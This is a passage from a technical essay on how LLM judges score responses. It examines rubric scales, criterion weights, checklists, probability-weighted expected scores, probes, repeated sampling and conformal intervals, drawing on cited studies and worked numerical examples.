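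Agreement between judges is an even weaker reason for choosing a short scale. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use stored memories, chose a five-point rubric after three judges scored 30 samples on scales with five to ten points. The judges gave identical scores to 40.0% of the samples on the five-point scale and 13.3% on the ten-point scale. But judges have more ways to disagree on a longer scale, and they would always agree on a scale with only one level. The variance of the scores, adjusted for scale length, differed much less (0.073 against 0.088).

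Li and colleagues also found that a judge's scores on different scales can disagree even after rescaling. On ToxiGen, a set of statements to rate for toxicity, the models' rescaled scores on the three scales agreed closely, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.949. On MT-Bench the average was 0.740, and the correlation for Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, was 0.479. An unknown part of that disagreement comes from random variation between runs. Still, when a judge separates two chatbot responses on a long scale, the difference may come from the change of scale rather than from a preference that the short scale hid.

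In a broader comparison, finer scales matched human scores slightly better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each, with three levels of prompt detail and four scales. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the scores differed from the human average by an average of 0.44 points on the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and 0.55 points on the coarser ones (1 to 7, and −3 to 3).

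Some of that gain is due to rounding. The average of ten or fifteen human ratings is usually a fraction, so a judge restricted to whole numbers will miss it by about a quarter of a point even if its judgement is perfect. Judges using the scale from −3 to 3 also rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they took 0 to mean neutral rather than the middle of the range. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, but excluding the −3-to-3 scale, the toxicity judges' averages differed by only 0.07 points from one scale to another. Rating a single sentence for toxicity is simpler than grading a chatbot's answer, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

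### Levels, criteria and checklists

A more detailed rubric can describe each level more fully, split quality into criteria that the judge scores separately, or replace scores with a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

More detailed level descriptions move or sharpen the boundaries between scores. If the egg rubric reserved a 5 for answers that give the two-hour rule, A and B would get different scores. If it only described "complete" and "clear" at greater length, both could still get a 5.

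Longer instructions can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched the known correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, but accuracy hardly changed. On a 1-to-5 scale, a similar shift would lower many scores but would separate two close responses only if a new boundary between scores fell between them.

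Splitting a score into criteria gives the total more possible values. The sum of six scores from 1 to 5 can be any whole number from 6 to 30, for 25 possible totals. Six yes-or-no questions give seven possible totals with equal weights, and up to 64 with suitably chosen weights. But someone has to choose the weights, and when two responses are close, that choice can decide which one scores higher.

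Suppose a judge scores A and B on correctness, relevance, clarity, tone, conciseness and safety. Both get a 4 on the first five. On safety, A gets a 5 and B, which omits the two-hour rule, gets a 2. If safety has weight w and the other criteria share the rest, the weighted averages are

A = 4 + w and B = 4 − 2w.

| Weight of safety | Weight of each other criterion | Average for A | Average for B | Rounded scores |
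|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 4.05 | 3.90 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.17 (equal weights) | 0.17 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 4.30 | 3.40 | 4 and 3 |

A leads by 3w, where w is the weight on safety, so it is ahead for any positive weight. But if the program rounds the averages to whole numbers, the answers tie unless w is above 0.25. Keeping the fractions avoids the tie but also preserves every small error in the six scores.

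The weights matter more when each response beats the other on some criterion. If B also gets a 5 for conciseness, because it is shorter, A's lead becomes three times the safety weight, minus the conciseness weight. With equal weights, A still wins, by 4.17 to 3.83. With the weights in the first row of the table, B wins, by 4.09 to 4.05, although the judge's scores on each criterion are the same.

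A single overall score leaves such trade-offs to the judge. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what judges do when the criteria conflict and the rubric gives no weights, so the rubric does not determine a winner. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 such pairs, each in both orders, and allowed it to leave a pair undecided. It chose a winner in 44% of the 400 cases, and in about two-thirds of those it stated no trade-off that would justify the choice. When the prompt explicitly told it to leave conflicts undecided, it never chose a winner.

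Six smaller judges followed instructions less closely. They were given only a list of which response was ahead on each criterion and told to leave conflicts undecided and not to count votes, but they still chose a winner in 9 to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Swapping the two responses reversed or removed many of those choices, but in all 577 cases where the same response won both times, that response was ahead on more criteria. These judges in effect gave every criterion the same weight, against their instructions. Pan and colleagues tested head-to-head comparisons, but a judge that combines several qualities into one score from 1 to 5 has to make the same kind of trade-off.

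Publishing the weights would make the trade-off visible, but it would not settle what each criterion's score should be. Pan and colleagues showed this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. They applied a rule that picks a response only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. When the rule used a person's own judgments on the three criteria, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used the average judgments of the other three people, it did so in 28.8%. The gap was almost the same when the rule used one other person's judgments, so averaging did not cause it. People's overall preferences largely matched their own judgments on the criteria, but they disagreed about how the responses measured up.

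### When more criteria add little information

Six criteria provide six pieces of information only if the judge assesses them separately. In a halo effect, a rater's general impression of a response influences the scores for every criterion. Sunkavalli measured this in essay scoring by removing the part of each score explained by the essay's overall quality, then checking whether the remainders were still correlated. Across twelve judges, the average correlation between remainders was 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters showed almost no halo effect on one set of essays but about as much as the judges on another, so the effect is not unique to language models.

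A correlation of that size makes averaging less useful. If the errors in k criterion scores have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as an average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent scores. For six criteria and r = 0.264 the result is 2.6. The remaining correlations may not consist entirely of error, so this is only a rough guide.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found a similar overlap in a rubric for reports by AI research agents. Across 210 attempts, the scores for its five criteria rose and fell together and probably reflected only two or three underlying qualities. The correlation between data integrity and correct execution, for example, was 0.74. Such overlap also unintentionally changes how much weight each quality gets. If an egg rubric scored both completeness and safety, B could lose points twice for the same missing sentence.

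Even with independent criteria, the ones on which two responses are equally good can only add noise. Suppose response A meets all six yes-or-no criteria and response B meets five, and the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently. A then scores higher 64% of the time, they tie 26% of the time, and B scores higher 10% of the time. If the judge assessed only the criterion on which they differ, A would score higher 81% of the time and B only 1%. A long checklist is useful when nobody knows in advance where the responses will differ, but each extra item gives less weight to the one that separates them.

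The relevant item may also be harder than average to judge. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for each of three research systems. The judges disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 verdicts. Their kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.477 for the least important criteria and above 0.53 for the others. It fell from 0.654 for the weakest system to 0.398 for the strongest.

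Good responses usually meet the main requirements, so they are likely to differ on minor points, where these judges agreed least. Kappa tends to fall when nearly all verdicts are the same, which may partly explain the low figure for the strongest system. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini accepted what Claude rejected, so the two judges also differed in strictness.

### Tests of detailed rubrics

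The results so far suggest that detail can hurt as well as help. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with a rubric:

- A single prompt contained the original rubric and asked for one score.
- A model rewrote the rubric in more detail before the judge used it, adding rules, examples and a role for the judge to play.
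- The judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each required item in a separate call, and the program added up the results.
- A model split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program tuned their weights on artificial examples.
- A program called DSPy rewrote the prompt repeatedly to reduce errors on artificial examples.

Five models graded 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier. Experts had scored all of them. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. A dash means the researchers did not use the method on that set.

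| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Yes-or-no items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it on all four sets. Splitting the rubric into weighted criteria made all five models less accurate on both sets where the researchers tried it, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. Separate yes-or-no items made all five models less accurate on the DNA orders but helped three of the smaller models on the biology answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

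The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single-rubric method on larger models with the same method on weaker ones, so it does not measure the benefit of a simple rubric. The single rubrics were also fairly detailed, with a description of every score or an expert's scoring guide. The results therefore favour using a good rubric in one step over processing it elaborately, but do not show that vague rubrics work as well as specific ones. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned methods adapted too closely to the artificial examples. They did not test reasoning models, and since they measured distance from expert scores, a method could do well in their tests and still give both responses the same score in most close pairs.

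*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists with eight judge models and found mixed results. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, which were sets of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, in six different ways. The judges used a checklist for every response, for none, or only where their repeated verdicts without one were inconsistent, as they are likely to be for close responses. This selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in head-to-head judgements for 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but in direct scoring from 1 to 5 for none of them.

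The method may explain part of this negative result. After answering the checklist, the judge still gave a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers rounded the average of ten of these scores to a whole number. Any finer distinction the checklist revealed could be lost at that step. The human scores were also an uncertain standard, since the three experts' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier half of the tasks and 0.519 on the harder half.

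Adding up the verdicts keeps those distinctions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) did this with questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The judges checked each response separately against five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or criteria written for the particular question. The question-specific criteria most often gave the better response the higher score. The coarser criteria caused many ties because judges tended to mark them as satisfied by both responses. However, the worse response in each pair was written by a model following criteria for unrelated questions, so the two were much further apart than the egg answers.

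In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on pairs of responses that were close. They also used HealthBench, and had GPT-4.1 introduce a single medically important flaw into a good answer, for example by deleting a warning sign that should send the patient to a doctor. GPT-4.1 then judged each pair six times, three in each order, with one of four kinds of guidance. The most detailed rubrics came from the researchers' own system, which searches medical sources, breaks what it finds into single facts and turns these into weighted criteria for the question.

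| Rubric | Tied | Sound answer ahead | Flawed answer ahead | Physicians' points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 18.5% | 2.8% | – |
| General criteria | 70.4% | 27.8% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Written for the question by GPT-4o | 68.6% | 30.4% | 1.0% | 40.8% |
| Written for the question from medical sources | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

Every tie in this experiment is an error, because one answer in each pair has a known flaw. The most detailed rubrics doubled the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly and produced no reversals, so they did more than break ties at random. The judge still tied 62% of the pairs.

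One likely reason is that a criterion can reveal only the flaws it covers, and even the best rubrics covered only half of the points physicians had listed. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's rubrics covered almost ten times as many of those points as the general criteria did but reduced ties by less than two percentage points. The judge was given both answers, which probably made the flaw easier to detect than in direct scoring. A model also chose the criteria's weights, from −10 to 10, without any test of how other weights would have changed the results.

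Another approach is to write the criteria after seeing the responses. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of machine-written rubrics, uses a prompt that shows a model two responses and asks for stricter yes-or-no criteria that only the better one passes. This should reduce ties, but almost any two texts differ in some way that a criterion could describe. "Mentions the two-hour limit" would put egg answer A ahead, and "uses fewer than ten words" would put B ahead. Whoever writes the criteria therefore has to decide which difference matters to the user before the judge scores the responses.

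## The spread of possible scores behind one printed score

Longer scales and more detailed rubrics are meant to get more information into the printed score. Some of the information missing from that score may already be in the judge's score distribution, the probabilities p(1) to p(5) that it assigns to the five scores for one response. Two responses can get the same printed score from quite different distributions.

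The mode of a distribution is its most likely score, which is what greedy decoding prints. The mean, or expected score, is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

E = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from E, weighted by the same probabilities. A standard deviation of 0 means the judge would print the same score every time.

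### Two responses that both get a 4

Suppose that a judge gives egg answers A and B the following probabilities.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.75 | 0.70 |

Greedy decoding prints a 4 for both, but A's expected score is 0.45 higher.

If the program instead draws one score at random for each response, A wins if it gets a 5 and B gets less (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27), if it gets a 4 and B gets a 2 or a 3 (0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18), or if it gets a 3 and B gets a 2 (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). A therefore wins 45.5% of the time, the two tie 41.5% of the time, and B wins the remaining 13%.

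Averaging several runs makes the comparison more reliable. With n runs of each response, the standard error of the gap between the two averages, which measures how much the gap varies by chance, is

√((0.60² + 0.70²) / n) ≈ 0.92 / √n.

With about 17 runs of each response, the expected gap of 0.45 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the observed gap is as likely to fall below 0.45 as above it, so it has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. Raising that chance to 80% takes 33 runs of each response.

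Someone who only wants to pick the response with the higher average needs fewer runs:

| Runs of each response | A ahead | Tied | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 41.5% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 88.6% | 6.0% | 5.4% |

The second run turns some of the ties into wins for A but does not make a reversal any less likely. With 17 runs, A is ahead about 97% of the time.

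### Reading the probabilities or repeating the run

A program can estimate the judge's score distribution by reading the token probabilities from one run, or by running the judge many times and counting the scores. The two methods give the same answer if the judge prints its score straight away, the program samples at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, and there are enough runs.

At any other temperature T, sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, A would get a 3 in about 5% of runs, a 4 in 69% and a 5 in 26%. A's average would stay at 4.20 but B's would rise to 3.81, so the gap would shrink slightly. At a temperature of 0, both averages would be 4, so there would be no gap.

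The methods can differ much more when the judge writes a justification first. Suppose that 10% of the justifications it writes for A make a score of 3 certain, 60% make a 4 certain and 30% make a 5 certain. Repeated runs would recover the distribution in the table, but reading the probabilities after any one justification would show only one score, with a probability of 1, because that justification has already determined it.

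Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared the two methods by having GPT-4o mini score 96,800 journal articles five times each from their titles and abstracts. The articles came from the UK's 2021 national research assessment, which uses a scale from 1 to 4. The token probabilities from one run closely matched the scores in the other runs, though not exactly.

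The probabilities also changed between identical queries. For one article, the probability of a 3 was 90, 82, 92, 82 and 92% in five queries, and the rest went to a 4. The expected score therefore ranged from 3.08 to 3.18. If two articles' expected scores differed by 0.1, one query for each would not be enough to tell which one the model rated higher.

Simply asking the model for its probabilities worked badly. Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o mini to list the percentage chance of each score. In the health and life sciences, more than half of its answers were the same list: 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 40% for a 3 and 30% for a 4. When the model scored the articles with that list, over 90% of the scores were 3s. Expected scores based on the stated percentages also matched the articles' quality much less well than ordinary scores did. (The assessment had destroyed the scores of individual articles,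 so the researchers used each department's average as a stand-in.)

Token probabilities are reported as natural logarithms. In one of Thelwall and Yang's examples, the logarithms for scores of 3, 2 and 4 were −0.0032, −5.75 and −9.88, which convert to probabilities of 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005 and give an expected score of 2.997. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens. The other two in this example were a space and the word "three", so the program treated the probability of a 1 as zero.

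These limits matter little on a short scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a list of five tokens would leave out nearly every score, and even the 20 tokens that *Auditing the Judge* reports as the limit for a commercial interface would leave out most of them. Some providers don't return probabilities at all, so the spread can only be estimated by running the judge repeatedly, as was the case with GPT-4 when Liu, Iter and colleagues wrote *G-EVAL*.

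### Whether the decimals carry information

The extra digits in an expected score of 4.20 could be noise rather than added precision. The first evidence was mixed. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with and without weighting on a set of news summaries that also had human scores. Weighting raised one measure of agreement in ranking, Spearman's correlation, from 0.502 to 0.514, but lowered another, Kendall's, from 0.446 to 0.418.

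Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the way Kendall's measure handles ties. A common version takes the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, and divides by

√(pairs the judge separates × pairs the human scores separate).

Kendall's measure can fall when decimals add real but weak information. Suppose that human scores separate all of 100 pairs, and that a judge orders 50 correctly, reverses 10 and ties 40. The measure is then 40 / √(60 × 100) = 0.52. If decimals break all 40 ties, 24 of them correctly, it falls to (74 − 26) / 100 = 0.48, even though 60% of the new distinctions are correct.

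In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) directly compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, the most likely score. They had GPT-4o and three smaller judges choose the better response in each pair from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with one preferred response each, and from MT-Bench. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Across judges, datasets and prompts, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

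Pairs that tied under greedy decoding give the clearest test of whether the decimals are noise. If they were, the expected score would pick the preferred response in half of these pairs. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, 17% of the RewardBench pairs tied, and the expected score picked the preferred response in 72% of those. For Llama 3.1 8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the expected score picked correctly in 69% of those.

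These ties account for almost all of the improvement. For GPT-4o, the expected score was right on 72% of the tied pairs, while the mode earned half a point for each. This difference adds 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0 to 88.0%. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. Where the modes already differed, the expected score was about as accurate as the mode.

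Wang and colleagues also had the judges score from 1 to 99 and rounded the expected scores to whole numbers. GPT-4o's rounded scores tied in only 3% of pairs, and its unrounded scores ranked 53% of those tied pairs correctly, which is close to chance. Llama's rounded scores tied in 7% of pairs, and its unrounded scores ranked 61% of those correctly. GPT-4o's 53% is imprecise because it is based on only about 90 pairs, but it suggests that differences of less than about one point on the 99-point scale mean little for that judge.

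The longer scale did not make the expected scores more accurate. Llama's accuracy stayed at 79.3%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 86.7%. GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often with 99 levels than with nine. If the token probabilities are available, there is thus little reason to choose a long scale just to avoid ties.

The expected score can also hide differences. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the mode can give very different distributions the same number, whereas the mean can separate them. But a certain 4 and an even chance of a 3 or a 5 have the same mean too. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the score is likely to fall below its expected value:

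r = √(Σ p(s) × (E − s)²), counting only the scores s below E.

The value of r is 0.41 for A and 0.54 for B, so their adjusted scores are 3.79 and 3.21. The gap grows from 0.45 to 0.58 because B's distribution has a longer tail of low scores. The ordinary mean already contained nearly all the useful information, since in the tests the adjustment raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points and in one case lowered it slightly.

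*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested small open judges on summaries, dialogue, translation and other tasks, using five scales from 1–3 to 1–100. Expected scores again usually matched human rankings more closely than the most likely scores did. Each of the five scales was best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Using expected scores therefore helped more consistently than using any particular scale.

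All these figures come from pairs or sets in which some response is clearly preferred. Many of the RewardBench pairs to which a judge gives the same score may still differ more than the two egg answers do, so accuracy on pairs that close could be lower than 70%.

### Reasoning before the score

Wang and colleagues ran each judge with and without reasoning before the score and found that reasoning narrowed the distribution in every case they measured. On RewardBench, the average spread of GPT-4o's scores, as a fraction of the scale's length, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. On a 1-to-5 scale, those would be 0.41 and 0.16 points. When the distribution is this narrow, the mean is nearly always close to the mode, so it adds less information.

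The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent when the judges scored each response separately.

| Judge | Mode, reasoning first | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, reasoning first | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean, but by only 1.4 points with the mode. GPT-4o was almost equally accurate with and without reasoning. Reasoning therefore mostly hurt small judges, whose reasoning may often be wrong, and 2026 models may behave more like GPT-4o or better. Wang and colleagues also tried only one reasoning prompt for each format.

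Wang and colleagues generated only one justification per response, by greedy decoding, and read the score probabilities after it, so the narrow distributions do not show that reasoning makes a judge more consistent. The total variance of a judge's scores is the average variance after a given justification plus the variance between the expected scores that different justifications lead to. Their method measures only the first part. In the example above, where each justification for A fully determines the score, it would give a spread of 0, although repeated runs have a spread of 0.60.

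Averaging over many justifications would capture both parts and keep whatever benefit the reasoning brings, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Thelwall and Yang found indirect support for it in their study of journal articles. When they used only the most likely score, a prompt that let GPT-4o mini discuss the article first gave better rankings than a short prompt that required the score at once. But the short prompt's probability-weighted scores had the highest correlation with departmental quality in 24 of 34 fields, which held 98% of the articles. Thelwall and Yang suggest that averaging many longer answers, perhaps 100, might be more accurate still, but they considered it too expensive to test.

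### The probability of "yes" and internal activations

Token probabilities need not come from a scale of scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues, who carried out the audit of twelve judges, also tested three ways to get a finer score from a single run without sampling:

- The weighted score is the expected score on a scale from 1 to 10, as in *G-EVAL*.
- The "yes" score is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good.
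- The probe score comes from the judge's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its next token. A probe is a small separate classifier that takes these numbers at the point where the score would come next, and learns from examples which patterns go with preferred responses.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the methods with printed scores from 1 to 10 on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties at random. In a second test, 22 models answered each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers compared each method's ranking of the answers with GPT-5 mini's. In the table, the first number is the average accuracy on pairs in percent, and the second is the rank correlation within each prompt. A dash means there is no result.

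| Judge | Printed score | Weighted score | "Yes" score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78 / 0.40 | 82 / 0.48 | 74 / 0.35 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 / 0.30 | 80 / 0.45 | 75 / 0.31 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 / 0.38 | 80 / 0.42 | 76 / 0.39 | 80 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 / 0.40 | 64 / −0.15 | 78 / 0.41 | 78 / 0.46 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66 / 0.25 | 0 / – | 7 / −0.05 | 73 / 0.36 |

The second test matters more for best-of-n selection. Weighting raised Llama's correlation from 0.30 to 0.45, a much larger improvement than its four-point gain on pairs would suggest. With 22 answers and only ten possible scores, many ties are unavoidable, so decimals can help more.

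Weighting failed for two of the five judges. Prometheus-v2 did not follow the new prompts, so its first token was not a usable score. Qwen3 14B's weighted scores ranked the answers slightly worse than chance, even though its printed scores were as good as those of other judges. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Their published formula also does not divide by the total probability of the valid scores. If their program left out that step too, a judge that often began its reply with another word would give low scores for reasons unrelated to quality. In either case, anyone who uses token probabilities needs to check that most of the probability falls on the scores.

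The "yes" scores were mostly close to 0 or 1. This matters little for ranking two responses, since 0.998 is still higher than 0.995, but it makes the score a poor measure of how good a response is. In a separate test, the "yes" scores of the three judges for which weighting worked had average correlations of 0.52 to 0.53 with human and GPT-4 ratings, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for their weighted scores.

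Probes worked for every judge the researchers tried them on, including the two for which weighting had failed. This suggests that those models' activations contained information about quality that their output probabilities did not show. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers do not offer, and its accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. With Phi-4, the probe was right on 88% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, compared with 59% for the printed scores. On UltraFeedback, the probe was right on only 68%, compared with 76% for the printed scores. For Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, the probes ranked the answers in the second test better when their training prompts came from the same dataset as the test, which probably gave them an advantage.

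### Repeated scoring

When the probabilities are hidden or the judge reasons before scoring, the main option is to run the judge several times. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this with GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of four responses. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and a tie counted as an error. Averaging eight runs raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, with most of the gain achieved by three runs.

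Much of that gain may come from counting ties as errors. If every tie was between the correct response and one other, breaking ties with a coin toss would have raised the single-run result to about 82% and the eight-run result to about 84%, leaving a gain of only about two points from repetition. That assumption is the most favourable to a single run, and the real gain is probably between two and ten points.

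Smaller judges gained more from averaging eight runs, with GPT-5.4 mini rising 14.4 points and GPT-5.4 nano 19.1, though nano still finished 7.8 points behind mini. Eight runs of mini reached 79.2% and cost 1.2 times as much as a single run of the full model. Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid, raised the full model's eight-run result by another 2.1 points. Averaging could not provide that guidance because every run used the same general instructions.

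In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open judges three times each on the same items. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For judgements of whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. It was lower for head-to-head judgements on MT-Bench, at 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

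On the summaries, taking the majority of the three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling (greedy decoding) lowers accuracy, but their evidence is thin. Accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average sampled run, and sampled runs differed from one another by about that much or more. It is safer to conclude that greedy decoding makes results repeatable but not more accurate.

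The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) tested this by having a model score one photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times. The averages of random subsets varied almost exactly as the rule predicts. The study settled on 50 runs because adding more reduces the error very little.

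But the curve has no obvious stopping point, and the number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap. If A and B differed by 0.10 instead of 0.45, with the same spreads, it would take about 326 runs of each for the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of how to compare the safety of models, ten runs per scenario kept the scores stable to within about one point in 100. Ten runs would then be enough to separate two scores five points apart, but not two scores one point apart.

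*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same limit for whole models. It repeated GPT-4o mini's judgements ten times. The remaining uncertainty was small enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

Judging every response the same number of times wastes runs when some scores vary much more than others. A response whose score never varies needs only a run or two. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) starts with a few runs of each response, then gives more to those whose scores vary most. This method reached the same precision as equal repetition in about half the time.

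A wide spread is only a weak sign that the judge is wrong, and a judge can also give the same wrong score in every run. In Lail and Markham's data, when an example the smaller model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the wrong one had the higher variance only 60% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

**Bias remains.** Errors that recur in every run do not average out. If a judge's expected score for a response is off by an amount b, and its scores have variance V, the average squared error after n runs is

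b² + V/n.

Suppose that expert raters would give A an average of 4.6. The judge's expected score is 4.20, so the squared bias, b², is 0.16. The average squared error of one run is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Averaging seventeen runs reduces it to 0.18, but no number of runs can reduce it below 0.16.

Repeating a comparison can make a wrong result look more certain. Suppose that 0.5 of A's 4.20 points came from a preference for longer answers unrelated to quality. Without that bias, A would score 3.70, slightly below B's 3.75. With the bias, a single run would put B ahead 13% of the time, but the average of 17 runs would almost always favour A. *CyclicJudge* (2026) therefore measures the systematic bias of judges separately from their random variation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that researchers need a set of items with human labels to correct the bias.

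### Intervals that include the human score

Human labels also make it possible to estimate how far a judge's score may be from the score a person would give. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced intervals for this purpose for judges of text, using conformal prediction. In its simplest form, people score a set of calibration items, and a program learns from some of them to predict the human score from the judge's probabilities. On the other items, it finds the distance q that 90% of its prediction errors fall within. For a new item, the interval runs from q below the prediction to q above it. As long as new items resemble the calibration items, about 90% of these intervals will contain the human score.

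Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied a more flexible version to three judges that assess answers about images. They used 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task, and each answer had a human score from 1 to 5. The 90% intervals were on average 2.85 to 3.13 points wide, on a scale that spans four points. An interval that wide around a score of 4 would typically rule out little more than a 1.

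The width of the intervals depended strongly on the task and the human scores. For one judge, LLaVA-Critic, the average width ranged from 2.08 points for judging the appeal of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics. The same judge's intervals were only 0.68 points wide on another dataset, of image captions, where each human score was an average from several people. The main dataset had one human rater per answer, so part of the width there comes from the raters' inconsistency rather than the judge's.

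Part of the intervals' width also came from compression: all three judges scored the worst answers too high, by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average, and the best answers too low, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Regression to the mean, which is stronger with a single human rater, probably exaggerates both figures. The judges' confidence did not indicate how wide the intervals would be. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its most probable score a probability above 0.99 for 83% of the answers, but it matched the human score on only 32% of them. Its intervals were still the narrowest of the three, because the program could use information in the small probabilities of the other scores.

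Such intervals do not measure how reliably a judge can tell which of two responses is better. If the judge's expected scores for A and B are 4.20 and 3.75, intervals three points wide overlap almost completely. But an error that affects both responses equally, such as general severity, widens both intervals without changing which score is higher. Kumar and colleagues found that, of 14 tasks, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on answers about charts (0.507), although the intervals there were 3.08 points wide. They conclude that judges can rank responses that they cannot score reliably. But this correlation is moderate at best, and because it comes from answers to many different questions, it does not show how often the judge would correctly order two close answers about the same chart.

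## The written justification and the score

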